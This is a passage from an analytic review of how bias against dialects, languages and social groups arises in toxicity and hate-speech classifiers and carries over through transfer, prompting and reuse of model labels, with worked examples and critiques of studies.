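Relabelling was the only approach that clearly helped on both. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite toxic AAE tweets in white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label to harmless if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 labels, 12% of the toxic AAE tweets, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. They warn against using the method in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. Still, relabelling corrects errors in the data that the other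 methods leave in place.

Repeating a method on a new dataset doesn't always work either. Garg and colleagues retested the second method in the table on two datasets. On the Founta data, it cut the false positive rate for AAE tweets from 11.5% to 7.5%, but on the Davidson data, it raised the rate from 0.9% to 30.8%. (Sap and colleagues had found a far higher uncorrected rate in the Davidson data, so the two teams probably counted different labels as toxic.) *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (written in 2020, posted in 2025) suggests that the balance of labels across dialects in the training data may be one reason results vary. Its debiasing methods had almost no effect on the dialect gap until the researchers rebuilt the training set to balance those labels, after which the methods seemed much more effective.

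More recent work tests whether a correction method works on more than one dataset, not whether a corrected classifier stays corrected on new data. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) applied explanation regularisation separately to Civil Comments and another Jigsaw dataset. It reduced several kinds of bias in both, most consistently the differences between groups in how much hate speech was missed. None of the six older methods they tried on BERT improved every measure. For race, adding copies of comments with group names swapped made scores depend much less on which group a comment mentioned, but raised the measure of differences in false positive rates from 0.5 to 5.9.

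Whether a correction appears to work can depend on the test. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned language models on one collection of text, and the average bias score fell by 9.9% on a small test set based on a survey but barely changed on a larger translated one. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem within a single dataset. Differences between groups in a validation sample predicted no better than chance which classifier would have the smallest differences in the test sample. The classifier that looks fairest on one sample may therefore not be the fairest even on new comments from the same source.

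## Does toxicity bias carry over between languages, or from text to speech?

Toxicity bias can carry over between languages. In the clearest case, a classifier trained on other languages flagged all 276 harmless Italian tweets that contained a common exclamation, while one trained on Italian tweets classified nearly all of them correctly. In speech, some classifiers that work from transcripts wrongly flag more clips when the speaker mentions a social group, and correcting the transcripts hardly helps. It is less clear how common these problems are in current models, because a large 2026 study of transfer between languages measured only overall performance.

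### Borrowing labels from another language

Developers have many labelled toxic comments in English and few in most other languages, so they often rely on the English ones. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, they fine-tune a model pretrained on text in many languages on labelled comments in one language, then use it in another without training it on any labelled comments in that second language.

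This works because a multilingual model tends to represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, even across languages. Training it to treat an English insult as toxic therefore also raises the toxicity score of the closest Italian word, but teaches it nothing about how Italians use that word. Proxy words may have preserved the bias against "gay" in scrubbed comments through the same mechanism.

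### An Italian exclamation

Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned multilingual BERT to detect hate speech against immigrants and women. The model was pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The hate speech data were in English, Italian and Spanish. The table shows macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Labelled training data | Italian, immigrants | Italian, women | Spanish, immigrants | Spanish, women |
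|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test language only | 0.777 | 0.808 | 0.630 | 0.839 |
| The other two languages | 0.706 | 0.440 | 0.657 | 0.603 |
| The other two, plus 1% of the test language's data | not reported | 0.660 | not reported | 0.702 |

Labels borrowed from another language worked fairly well for detecting hate against immigrants but badly for hate against women. Much of the difference came from swearing. The Italian phrase "porca puttana" combines the words for "pig" and "whore", but Italians use it much as English speakers use "bloody hell". In one harmless tweet, the writer used it while asking how anyone could break a washing machine.

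Of the 1,000 tweets in the Italian test set, 294 contained "porca puttana" or a similar phrase. The classifier trained on other languages labelled 9 of these correctly, while the one trained on Italian labelled 291 correctly. The 276 harmless tweets containing "porca puttana" were enough to give the first classifier a false positive rate of at least 28%. The problem was milder in Spanish. On tweets containing "puta", which is both a sexist insult and an exclamation, the classifier trained on other languages was right 58% of the time, compared with 82% for the one trained on Spanish.

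Nozza kept the pretrained model and the test tweets the same and changed only the labelled data, which is close to the ideal experiment for bias transfer. The error can't be a shared bias, since training on the Italian data doesn't produce it. But the Italian classifier may have learned its own shortcut of treating any tweet with "porca puttana" as non-misogynous. None of the test tweets containing the phrase was misogynous, so this shortcut would have caused no errors on them.

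Adding 25 Italian tweets, 1% of the Italian training data, raised macro-F1 from 0.440 to 0.660, recovering much of the lost performance. The linear rule would predict this improvement if some of those tweets contained the exclamations.

Nozza also removed the exclamations from the data, and the score for training on English and testing on Italian rose from 0.449 to 0.662. The English tweets must have contained few, if any, Italian exclamations, so most of the gain presumably came from removing them from the test data. The gain confirms that the phrases caused many of the errors, but a developer couldn't use this method to fix them.

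These results are now mainly of historical interest. Nozza found a similar drop with XLM-R, a stronger multilingual model of the time, but both models are very small by current standards. A recent language model has probably been trained on enough Italian to interpret the phrase correctly, though fine-tuning it on English labels could still cause it to flag the phrase.

### The same language in another country

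A classifier can misjudge local words even within one language. A word that is harmless in one country may be rare in comments from another, or appear there mostly in hostile comments, and a local slur may not appear there at all. Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, looked for biases of this kind. They point out that earlier studies had covered only a few kinds of disparity, and only groups for which labelled data or word lists already existed. Testing only the words on such a list would miss a bias against a local word that isn't on it.

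### Labels or multilingual pretraining?

The Italian errors depended on the labels, but pretraining on many languages could also add bias. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) separated these two sources of bias by comparing three models in each of five languages: Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, German and English. Sentiment analysis rates how positive a text is, so their results apply to toxicity only by analogy.

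| Model | Pretraining text | Labelled product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | Target language | Target language |
| Mixed | Many languages | Target language |
| Zero-shot | Many languages | English |

If the mixed model is more biased than the monolingual one, the extra bias came from multilingual pretraining. Any further increase in the zero-shot model came from the English reviews.

The models scored pairs of template sentences, which differed only in the person they mentioned, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The measure was

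bias = average of (score with the privileged group − score with the minoritised group)

A bias of 0.12 would mean, for instance, that 12 of every 100 reviews mentioning the minoritised group lost a point.

Zero-shot transfer generally increased bias, and racial bias changed the most. The team attributes most of the increase to multilingual pretraining and a smaller part to the English reviews. As the team had predicted, the direction in which gender bias shifted depended on whether the target language has grammatical gender.

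The comparison between the last two models is imperfect because the zero-shot model learned from more than 2 million English reviews and the others from 200,000 each. The finding may also understate the role of labels in toxicity detection. Product reviews rarely discuss social groups, so they have little bias about groups to pass on, whereas toxic comments often name a group. The pretrained models date from around 2018, so results may differ with newer ones.

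### Fourteen languages

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, tested newer models on far more languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on hate speech data in one language at a time and tested each classifier in all 14 languages, including Turkish, Arabic, Bengali, Malay, English and Korean. Each training set had between about 2,000 and 9,000 posts, roughly half of them hateful, and they averaged results over five runs. Two of Google's smaller Gemma models showed the same general pattern.

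The best training data were usually in the test language, with a macro-F1 of 96 out of 100 for English, but some borrowed labels did well:

- Training on Urdu gave a score of 85 on Hindi.
- Training on Arabic gave 80 on Persian, better than training on the small Persian dataset.
- Training on Indonesian gave 78 on Malay, but training on Malay gave only 63 on Indonesian.
- Training on English gave 78 on French and 69 on German.
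- Training on Chinese gave 38 on Arabic.

Similarity between the two languages was the best predictor of success, with a rank correlation of 0.46. The correlation was 0.35 for overlap in the years the posts were collected and −0.19 for the difference in the number of hateful training posts. These correlations are modest, since even 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks.

They are also hard to interpret because there was only one dataset per language, so a change of language was also a change of topics, annotators and definitions. The English, French, German and Spanish datasets came from the same project, which may partly explain why classifiers transferred well among them.

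Bokaei and colleagues also read some of the posts that the classifiers had labelled correctly or incorrectly. The classifiers recognised open insults even when trained on a distant language, but they often missed remarks that relied on local history or politics. A classifier trained on Spanish recognised crude abuse of feminists in Chinese but missed a historical allusion that belittled women. One trained on Korean did better on such remarks.

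The study does not report errors by group, so it can't show whether toxicity bias transferred. Half the posts in the Arabic test set were hateful, so a classifier would score 33 by flagging every post or by flagging none. The classifier trained on Chinese scored 38, which is so close to 33 that the score doesn't show whether it flagged too many posts or too few.

Some of the figures for combined training also need checking. Training on clusters of languages that transferred well to each other raised scores by an average of 5.6 points according to the text, but by 2.9 according to the table. In another test, the team trained on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian, without Arabic, and reported a score of 93 on Arabic. Training on Arabic itself gave 91, and training on Persian alone gave 63. The jump from 63 to 93 is surprisingly large, possibly because some Arabic posts stayed in the training data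 by mistake.

### Imported norms or weak Bangla?

A language model can mislabel text in a less common language because it applies foreign ideas of what is offensive, or because it doesn't understand the text well. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 language models label 5,000 comments in Bangla (Bengali). Half the comments were neutral, and the rest belonged to five overlapping categories of hateful content. All the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones.

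Agreement with the human labels varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the smallest Llama model scored 0.04 and the largest 0.75 when they answered as female annotators. Size did not fully explain the differences, since a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.73 and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.24.

To measure bias, Hasan and colleagues changed the identity that the prompt gave the annotator, for example from "journalist" to "not journalist", and checked how much the labels changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a mismatch of 31% on that pair. The smallest Llama model had a mismatch of 0.6% between "female" and "not female", but its labels agreed with people's barely more often than chance. Its low mismatch therefore doesn't show that the model is fair, since a model that gave every comment the same label would have a mismatch of zero.

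The test also changes who is supposedly judging the comment, not who the comment is about, so it can't show whether a model flags harmless comments about Hindus more often than harmless ones about Muslims.

Agreement near chance looks more like a poor grasp of Bangla, or trouble following the instructions, than like imported norms. Some errors probably come instead from overlap between the labels, since scores improved when the team used fewer categories, and removing "offensive" helped most. It remains unclear whether the better models' errors reflect imported norms. One comment called for an official to be beaten with shoes and thrown out of an organisation. The annotators labelled it as violence, but a model could understand every word and still take it for a conventional insult.

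Testing models on English translations of the same comments would help separate the explanations. If a model did much better on a careful translation, its weak Bangla would be the likely problem. If it made the same mistakes in English, and its labels matched American readers' labels better than Bangladeshi readers', imported norms would be more likely. Hasan and colleagues did not make this comparison. Even a good translation can lose the tone of an insult, so Bangla speakers would have to check it.

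### From text to speech

Many systems detect toxic speech by transcribing it and then running a text classifier on the transcript. The classifier's bias can carry over to speech, and the transcription can add mistakes. A classifier that works directly on the audio might avoid some of these errors by using the speaker's tone.

Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested this on 1,954 short clips in English and Spanish. They labelled each clip for toxicity and for any social groups it mentioned, then compared four classifiers. The last column shows how the false positive rate changed when a clip mentioned a group.

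| Classifier | Training | Input when in use | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | None (word list) | Transcript | Rose |
| Detoxify | Text | Transcript | Fell |
| MuTox-ASR | Text and speech | Transcript | Rose |
| MuTox | Text and speech | Transcript and audio | Fell |

MuTox and MuTox-ASR make the best comparison because both were trained on text and speech together. Without audio, the classifier wrongly flagged clips that mentioned women more often than clips that mentioned no group. With audio, it flagged them less often, and it wrongly flagged no clips that mentioned Muslims. Both versions over-flagged clips that mentioned Black people, and did so even more for clips that mentioned white people.

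Detoxify also had a low false positive rate on group mentions, though, so audio was not essential for achieving one. Neither Detoxify nor MuTox flagged any of the 48 clips whose toxicity the annotators couldn't settle. MuTox's lower bias came with weaker detection overall, since it had the worst F1 of the four. Bell and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and ran no significance tests. Some groups appear in few clips, so the differences for those groups could be due to chance.

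The annotators corrected 21% of the transcripts. Using the corrected versions improved F1 slightly but barely changed the false positives on group mentions. This makes sense because an accurate transcript still contains the words that mislead the classifier. For example, one harmless Spanish clip describes a very bad man who killed many Jews, and a classifier that treats a violent verb next to the name of a religious group as toxic would flag it even with a perfect transcript. Detoxify and MuTox-ASR had very different error rates on the same transcripts, so the difference must come from the classifiers.

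The experiment doesn't show that text training passed a bias on to speech. Testing that would require training MuTox on different text while keeping the audio the same. Detoxify was trained on Wikipedia and Civil Comments data that Google Translate had translated into other languages, which is an obvious possible source of such a bias. But its false positives fell when clips mentioned a group.

Bell and colleagues did not test bias against speakers, where better transcription may matter more. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents, and those mistakes could turn harmless words into offensive ones. It also tends to be less accurate in languages with little recorded speech, so the results for English and Spanish may not hold for those languages.

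## Does bias carry over when a language model is prompted instead of fine-tuned?

Gender stereotypes carry over almost unchanged when a language model is prompted to work out whom a pronoun refers to. It is unknown whether toxicity bias also carries over. Prompted models misjudge text about some groups more than others, but apparently no study has traced those errors to pretraining. Different instructions or further training can also change a model's toxicity judgements a great deal.

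### What prompting leaves in place

Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights. A developer writes an instruction such as "Is this text hate speech? Answer yes or no", adds the comment to be classified and reads the answer. A zero-shot prompt includes no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some.

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase an association between "gay" and hostility, as fine-tuning on enough harmless comments could. But it avoids the bias that fine-tuning on labelled comments can add. The prompt's wording can also change how much the association affects the answer.

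After pretraining, most models that people prompt go through instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests, and safety training, which teaches them to avoid harmful answers. Either could weaken a bias from pretraining or add a new one.

### Gender bias in pronouns

Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tested Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, like "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was." In half of them, the pronoun could refer to either person. For each occupation, they calculated

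selection bias = share of times chosen with a male pronoun − share with a female pronoun

Each model's gender bias was measured once when it continued a text (its intrinsic bias) and again when it answered a multiple-choice question in a prompt. Across occupations, the two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or above when the models were prompted to give fair answers or sexist ones.

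This result is about gender and pronouns, not toxicity, and it is weaker evidence of transfer than the correlations suggest. For Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with the multiple-choice prompt, but the correlation was still 0.94 because the same occupations had the largest biases. All the models had been instruction-tuned, and the experiment compares two ways of questioning the same model, so it can't show which stage of training produced the bias.

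*Bias after Prompting*, the group's follow-up, helps with the second problem by including two base models, which were pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The table compares their intrinsic bias with that of their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Average bias, base | Average bias, instruction-tuned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.9% | 34.1% | 0.99 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9% | 29.5% | 0.98 |

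The bias was there before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't have created it. The tuning data might contain the same stereotypes and reinforce them, but the simplest explanation is that most of the bias survived from pretraining. The researchers, however, claim only a correlation.

Their results for other groups are less convincing. On a question-answering test, the correlation between intrinsic and prompted bias was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.47 for sexual orientation. But the age correlation is based on only two groups, old and not old, with five runs each. If the runs barely differ, two groups will almost always give a correlation near 1 or −1.

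### Can a prompt remove the bias?

*Bias after Prompting* also tests prompts meant to reduce bias. These are results for Llama 3 8B on the pronoun task:

| Addition to the prompt | Average bias | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence, such as "all people are alive" | 28.9% | 0.98 |
| A second prompt asking the model to remove bias from its answer | 29.6% | 0.97 |
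| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| A claim that most people in each job are of the less expected gender | 9.3% | −0.47 |
| The same claim about all people in each job | 18.1% | −0.62 |

Asking the model to correct itself had no effect on the bias, while the placeholders removed about four fifths of it. The false claims about jobs reversed the pattern, so the model tended to match men with jobs it had associated with women.

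The paper concludes that no method reliably stops the transfer, partly because the placeholder method left correlations of 0.88 or more in the other three models. But the method did substantially reduce the size of their biases, which matters more to the people affected than the correlation does. A prompt can evidently suppress much of a bias without changing any weights, but the bias may return with a different prompt.

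Stereotypes may affect toxicity classification less than pronoun resolution. When a pronoun could refer to either person, the model has little besides stereotypes to rely on. With the multiple-choice prompt, Llama 3 70B had an average bias of 17.1% on ambiguous sentences and 2.7% on clear ones. For a toxicity classifier, "I am a gay man" is a clear case, but jokes and reclaimed slurs are often ambiguous.

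### Different models, different judgements

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, all of which have since been overtaken. Four were general language models that they prompted for a hate score, two were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and one was Perspective API. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by inserting 125 groups into the same phrases. Here are the average scores for two of the groups, on a scale of 0 to 1, from six of the systems:

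| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Some of the disagreement comes from how each system uses the scale. Mistral's service gave nearly everything a high score and seemed to flag text only above 0.63, while OpenAI's seemed to use a cut-off of 0.40. But differences in scale can't explain why OpenAI's service gave the lowest score of the six systems for one group and the second highest for the other. Its scores for the two groups differed by 0.40, while those from GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, differed by only 0.12.

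So models from the same company can have different patterns of bias. This is only weak evidence against the idea that pretraining alone determines the pattern, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it built the moderation service. Definitions of hate speech may also matter, since most hate speech policies don't treat "woke people" as a protected group.

The positive sentences that Fasching and Lelkes also wrote about the groups are more informative about toxicity bias. Five of the seven systems gave the positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02. Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1, but the reported high scores are mostly for groups such as white nationalists. Many moderators would want to flag praise for white nationalists, so these scores are poor evidence of bias against minorities.

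The systems disagreed much more about positive sentences containing slurs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored those with slurs for Black people between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Either could be right, because it's unclear from the sentences whether the speaker belongs to the group.

### Assigned personas

The same model can also classify a tweet differently depending on the persona it is prompted to adopt. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, prompted four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer as one of the 16 types in the Myers–Briggs personality test. On 20,620 tweets from the Davidson dataset, Qwen2.5 7B gave different answers as ENFP and ESFP 63% of the time, although these types differ in only one of the test's four letters.

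With the ESFP persona, the model always chose "yes" over "no", so it labelled every tweet hate speech. With the ENFP persona, it must have answered "no" to about 63% of them. Pretraining can't explain the difference, since the model's weights were the same for both.

However, annotators had labelled every tweet hateful or offensive, so the experiment doesn't measure false positives on harmless text. It also doesn't show whether a persona affects some groups more than others. A persona might make the model flag more text of every kind while leaving a bias from pretraining unchanged.

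Even then, the FPR gap could change a lot. Suppose a model scores each harmless comment and flags it if the score is above 0. Scores average −3 for ordinary comments and −2 for comments with an identity term, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A stricter prompt adds the same amount to every score.

| Prompt | Ordinary comments flagged | Identity-term comments flagged | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
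| Original | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2 points |
| Adds 2 to every score | 15.9% | 50.0% | 34 points |
| Adds 5 to every score | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2 points |

In these invented numbers, the bias in the model's scores is always 1, but the gap ranges from 2 to 34 points. A small gap after prompting therefore doesn't prove that little bias carried over, and a larger one doesn't prove that the prompt added bias.

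### When a definition doesn't help

Wang and Song tried to correct group errors with a clear definition of hate speech instead of a persona. They tested the four Chinese models in their audit, where Hy4 Preview and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek Flash had missed more hate against women than against other groups. For example, Hy4 Preview treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

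Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition names sex as a protected characteristic but does not mention immigrants. The table shows how much more often each model missed hate against one group than identical hate against the other groups.

| Model and group | Without definition | With definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview, women | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
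| DeepSeek Flash, women | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Hy4 Preview, immigrants | 2.9 points | 6.7 points |

Neither improvement for women was statistically significant, but the increase for immigrants was. Hy4 Preview followed the definition when the definition left a group out, but largely failed to follow it when the definition named one. A moderation team that writes its policy into a prompt should therefore test every group the policy names.

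Researchers found the same weakness in fine-tuned BERT classifiers in 2021. It could come from pretraining, if web text often treats hostility to women as a private quarrel, or from similar examples in the labelled and safety data. A third model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two hateful statements about women, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

### What happens between pretraining and the prompt

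*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides the best evidence that later training can change toxicity judgements. It tested models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmless, from seven safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. A version further trained on a reasoning model's output flagged 17% of the harmless items and missed 21% of the harmful ones. Both models had the same pretraining, so that can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may come from the second model's chance to reason before it answered.

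Hu also tested four dedicated safety classifiers, language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. All four flagged a smaller share of harmless text than the general models' average of 33%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. These rates aren't broken down by group or dialect, so they don't show whose harmless text the classifiers still flag.

Safety training may also hide a bias without removing it. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini avoided stereotypes on tasks that looked like bias tests but showed them on other tasks. Grok-4.1, which the paper describes as less aligned, showed them on both kinds of task. If toxicity bias behaves the same way, template sentences such as "I am a gay man" would make a model look fairer than it is on real comments. But these models come from different companies and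 differ in pretraining as well as safety training.

Hidden bias is likely to appear in how models respond to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which models were fairly positive about African Americans when a prompt named the group, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested their race.

Later training can even work against a dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it what people prefer. The reward models often scored AAE texts lower than matching texts in white-aligned English. They were also about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for AAE texts. A language model trained with them could learn to disfavour the dialect, even if its own pretraining had not taught it to. But reward models usually start from pretrained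 models, so the bias could still come indirectly from pretraining.

In contrast, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found larger differences in how Llama 3.1 8B responded to questions written in AAE when it used an "uncensored" version without the safeguards. The study tested answers to reasoning questions, not toxicity judgements.

### Group errors in current systems

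Several recent tests have found toxicity bias in publicly available systems, but the tests rarely show where the bias came from. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), commercial moderation services gave harmless sentences about most minorities somewhat higher hate scores than sentences about majority groups. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

Older detectors still have trouble with the word "gay". *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated the HateBench test on text from newer language models. Among passages about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, so only about 15% of its flags were right. One of the wrongly flagged passages began "Gay people are awesome". Perspective is not a prompted language model, so this result doesn't show that the problem has carried over to newer systems.

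The prompted models in Wang and Song's audit may have less of this bias than early classifiers, at least on short, plain sentences. Even GLM-5.3-Flash's 3.6-point excess for Black people on matched sentences is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Comparable figures for harmless AAE posts are harder to find, but *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a suitable method, in which language models rate the same statements in several dialects.

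Breaking the judgement into smaller questions could help. In *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles et al., 2026), a language model answered ten questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether it is hostile, and a simple decision tree turned the answers into a label. The method held up better on new datasets than fine-tuned classifiers did. It might also reduce false positives on identity terms, because mentioning a group and attacking it are separate questions. But the decision tree learns from labelled comments, so it could still pick up their bias.

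### A direct test

The pronoun experiments suggest a similar test for toxicity. Researchers could ask a base model, its instruction-tuned version and its safety-trained version to judge the same harmless sentences with and without an identity term. If only the safety-trained version judges the sentences differently when the term is present, the difference must have come from safety training. If the base model does so too, the difference probably came from pretraining.

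Base models often don't answer questions properly, so the team should compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of reading the generated text. Comparing these probabilities directly would also avoid the cut-off problem in the invented example. Worked examples in the prompt would make the base model easier to use, but they are labelled data and could introduce their own bias. The team would need to repeat the test with several prompts to check that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Hu found that swapping the letters of the two answer options reversed the balance between false alarms and misses in 4 of 12 tests.

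The test also needs many sentences. Suppose a model flags 5% of harmless sentences about one group and 2% about another. With the 96 harmless templates that Wang and Song used for each group, the standard error of that 3-point gap is about 2.6 points if the errors are independent. With 1,000 sentences per group, it falls to about 0.8 points.

This comparison would still not fully separate transfer from shared bias, because the later training data may contain the same associations as the pretraining text. To separate the two, researchers would have to change the pretraining. They could train two copies of a base model on additional texts that differ in how they use an identity term, then give both copies the same instruction tuning, safety training and prompt. Any difference in toxicity bias between the copies, beyond chance, would have come from the added text.

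There seems to be no published test of either kind for toxicity bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) comes close by prompting both base and instruction-tuned models to judge whether text is harmful, but its main results are overall scores such as accuracy and F1. Hu has released every model's decision on every item, so anyone can look for group differences, but only about 100 of the harmless items come from ToxiGen, the benchmark of statements about social groups. This leaves too few items per group to detect anything but a very large gap.

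## Does bias spread when one model's output becomes another's training data?

Bias can spread this way, and it can change form. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API to filter a language model's training text. Perspective tends to over-flag AAE, and the filtered model was worse at predicting it. Bias can also spread more directly, when one toxicity classifier is trained on another's labels. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers have used Perspective's labels this way, but they did not measure how much bias was passed on.

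### Four uses of a model's output

Developers reuse a model's output in at least four ways:

- *As labels.* A model scores comments, and a new classifier learns to reproduce the scores. The old model's errors become correct answers.
- *As a filter.* A model scores web pages, and the developer deletes those above a cut-off before pretraining. The new model learns nothing from pages that the filter wrongly removed.
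- *As a score to train against.* A language model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- *As synthetic text.* A language model writes new training examples, which may repeat its own stereotypes.

Of these, only labels directly teach a new model what counts as toxic. A filter biased against AAE leaves the next model with less AAE to learn from, but doesn't teach it that AAE is toxic.

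### Perspective as labeller, filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen criticise it, and the other 223 use it in these ways:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline for other toxicity classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering pretraining text | 29 |

They describe a loop in which researchers labelled datasets with Perspective's scores, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective or a benchmark that Perspective had labelled. One such benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, uses 100,000 text openings to test whether a language model continues them in a toxic way.

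The loop hides errors. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic. The labelling tool flags 80 of the toxic comments and 40 harmless ones that mention a minority group. One new classifier copies the tool exactly, and another has learned not to flag the 40 harmless comments.

| Classifier | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Accuracy by the tool's labels | Accuracy by correct labels |
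|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 80 | 40 | 100% | 94% |
| Corrected version | 80 | 0 | 96% | 98% |

The corrected classifier is better but scores lower, so a developer who trusted the benchmark would choose the biased one. Measuring the gap in false positive rates wouldn't reveal the bias either, because the exact copy of the tool has no false positives for any group when judged by the tool's own labels.

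Human labels stop a tool's bias from spreading through training data only if they are independent of the tool. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the same annotation scheme that produced Perspective's training data. Perspective can therefore agree well with these benchmarks by following the scheme, even if the scheme is wrong.

When two models share a bias, it is easy to assume that one passed it to the other. Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective. If both models over-flag "gay", the most likely reason is that they were trained on similar human labels.

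### How a cut-off changes the bias in labels

Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, but most datasets need a yes-or-no label. Researchers therefore choose a cut-off, such as 0.7, and according to Hartmann and colleagues they often don't report it.

The choice can determine how much bias the labels pass on. A linear classifier's weights stop changing once its predicted probability matches the label, even if that label is another model's score. Suppose the old model gives every harmless comment containing "gay" a score of 0.6.

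| Label for these comments | What the new classifier learns to predict |
|---|---|
| The raw score | 0.6 |
| Toxic if the score is above 0.5 | Close to 1 |
| Toxic if the score is above 0.7 | Close to 0 |

When a classifier is trained on another model's output, the same bias can pass on unchanged, grow to near certainty, or disappear. Real scores vary from comment to comment, so the effect would be less extreme, but the new classifier can still end up more biased than its source.

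A high cut-off doesn't guarantee accurate labels. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to an even mix of toxic and harmless comments, which hardly any website has. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that mix. If only 3% of a site's comments are toxic, the odds become

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.03 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 0.07

or a chance of about 7%. More than nine in ten comments with that score would be harmless, and any group whose comments the tool scores too high would account for too many of them.

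A single cut-off also leads to different errors in different languages. *Toxic Bias* found that Perspective rates German as more toxic than other languages, and Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A team that labelled a multilingual collection with one cut-off would probably mark too much German as toxic and miss abuse in Hindi.

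Labels from a prompted language model can pass on errors in the same way, and they depend on the prompt as well as the model. In the Bangla experiment, many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels changed when the prompt gave the annotator a different identity.

A team could measure the transfer by training one classifier on people's labels and another on the model's labels for the same comments, then comparing their errors. People mislabel AAE too, so similar error gaps in the two classifiers would not prove that the model's labels were fair. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores that would allow this test for Perspective, since toxicity datasets normally come with human labels. But the archive holds only scores and record identifiers, so a researcher would have to find the texts separately, and some have probably disappeared.

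### Repeating old results after the shutdown

Perspective was an unstable standard even while it was running, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. In 2023, Pozzobon and others rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts were reclassified from toxic to harmless and only 232 the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a well-known ranking.

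Changes to Perspective over time complicate any claim that a classifier inherited its bias from Perspective. If a team trained a classifier on Perspective scores from 2020 and compared it with Perspective in 2023, a difference between the two might mean that the classifier had unlearned the bias, or only that Perspective had changed.

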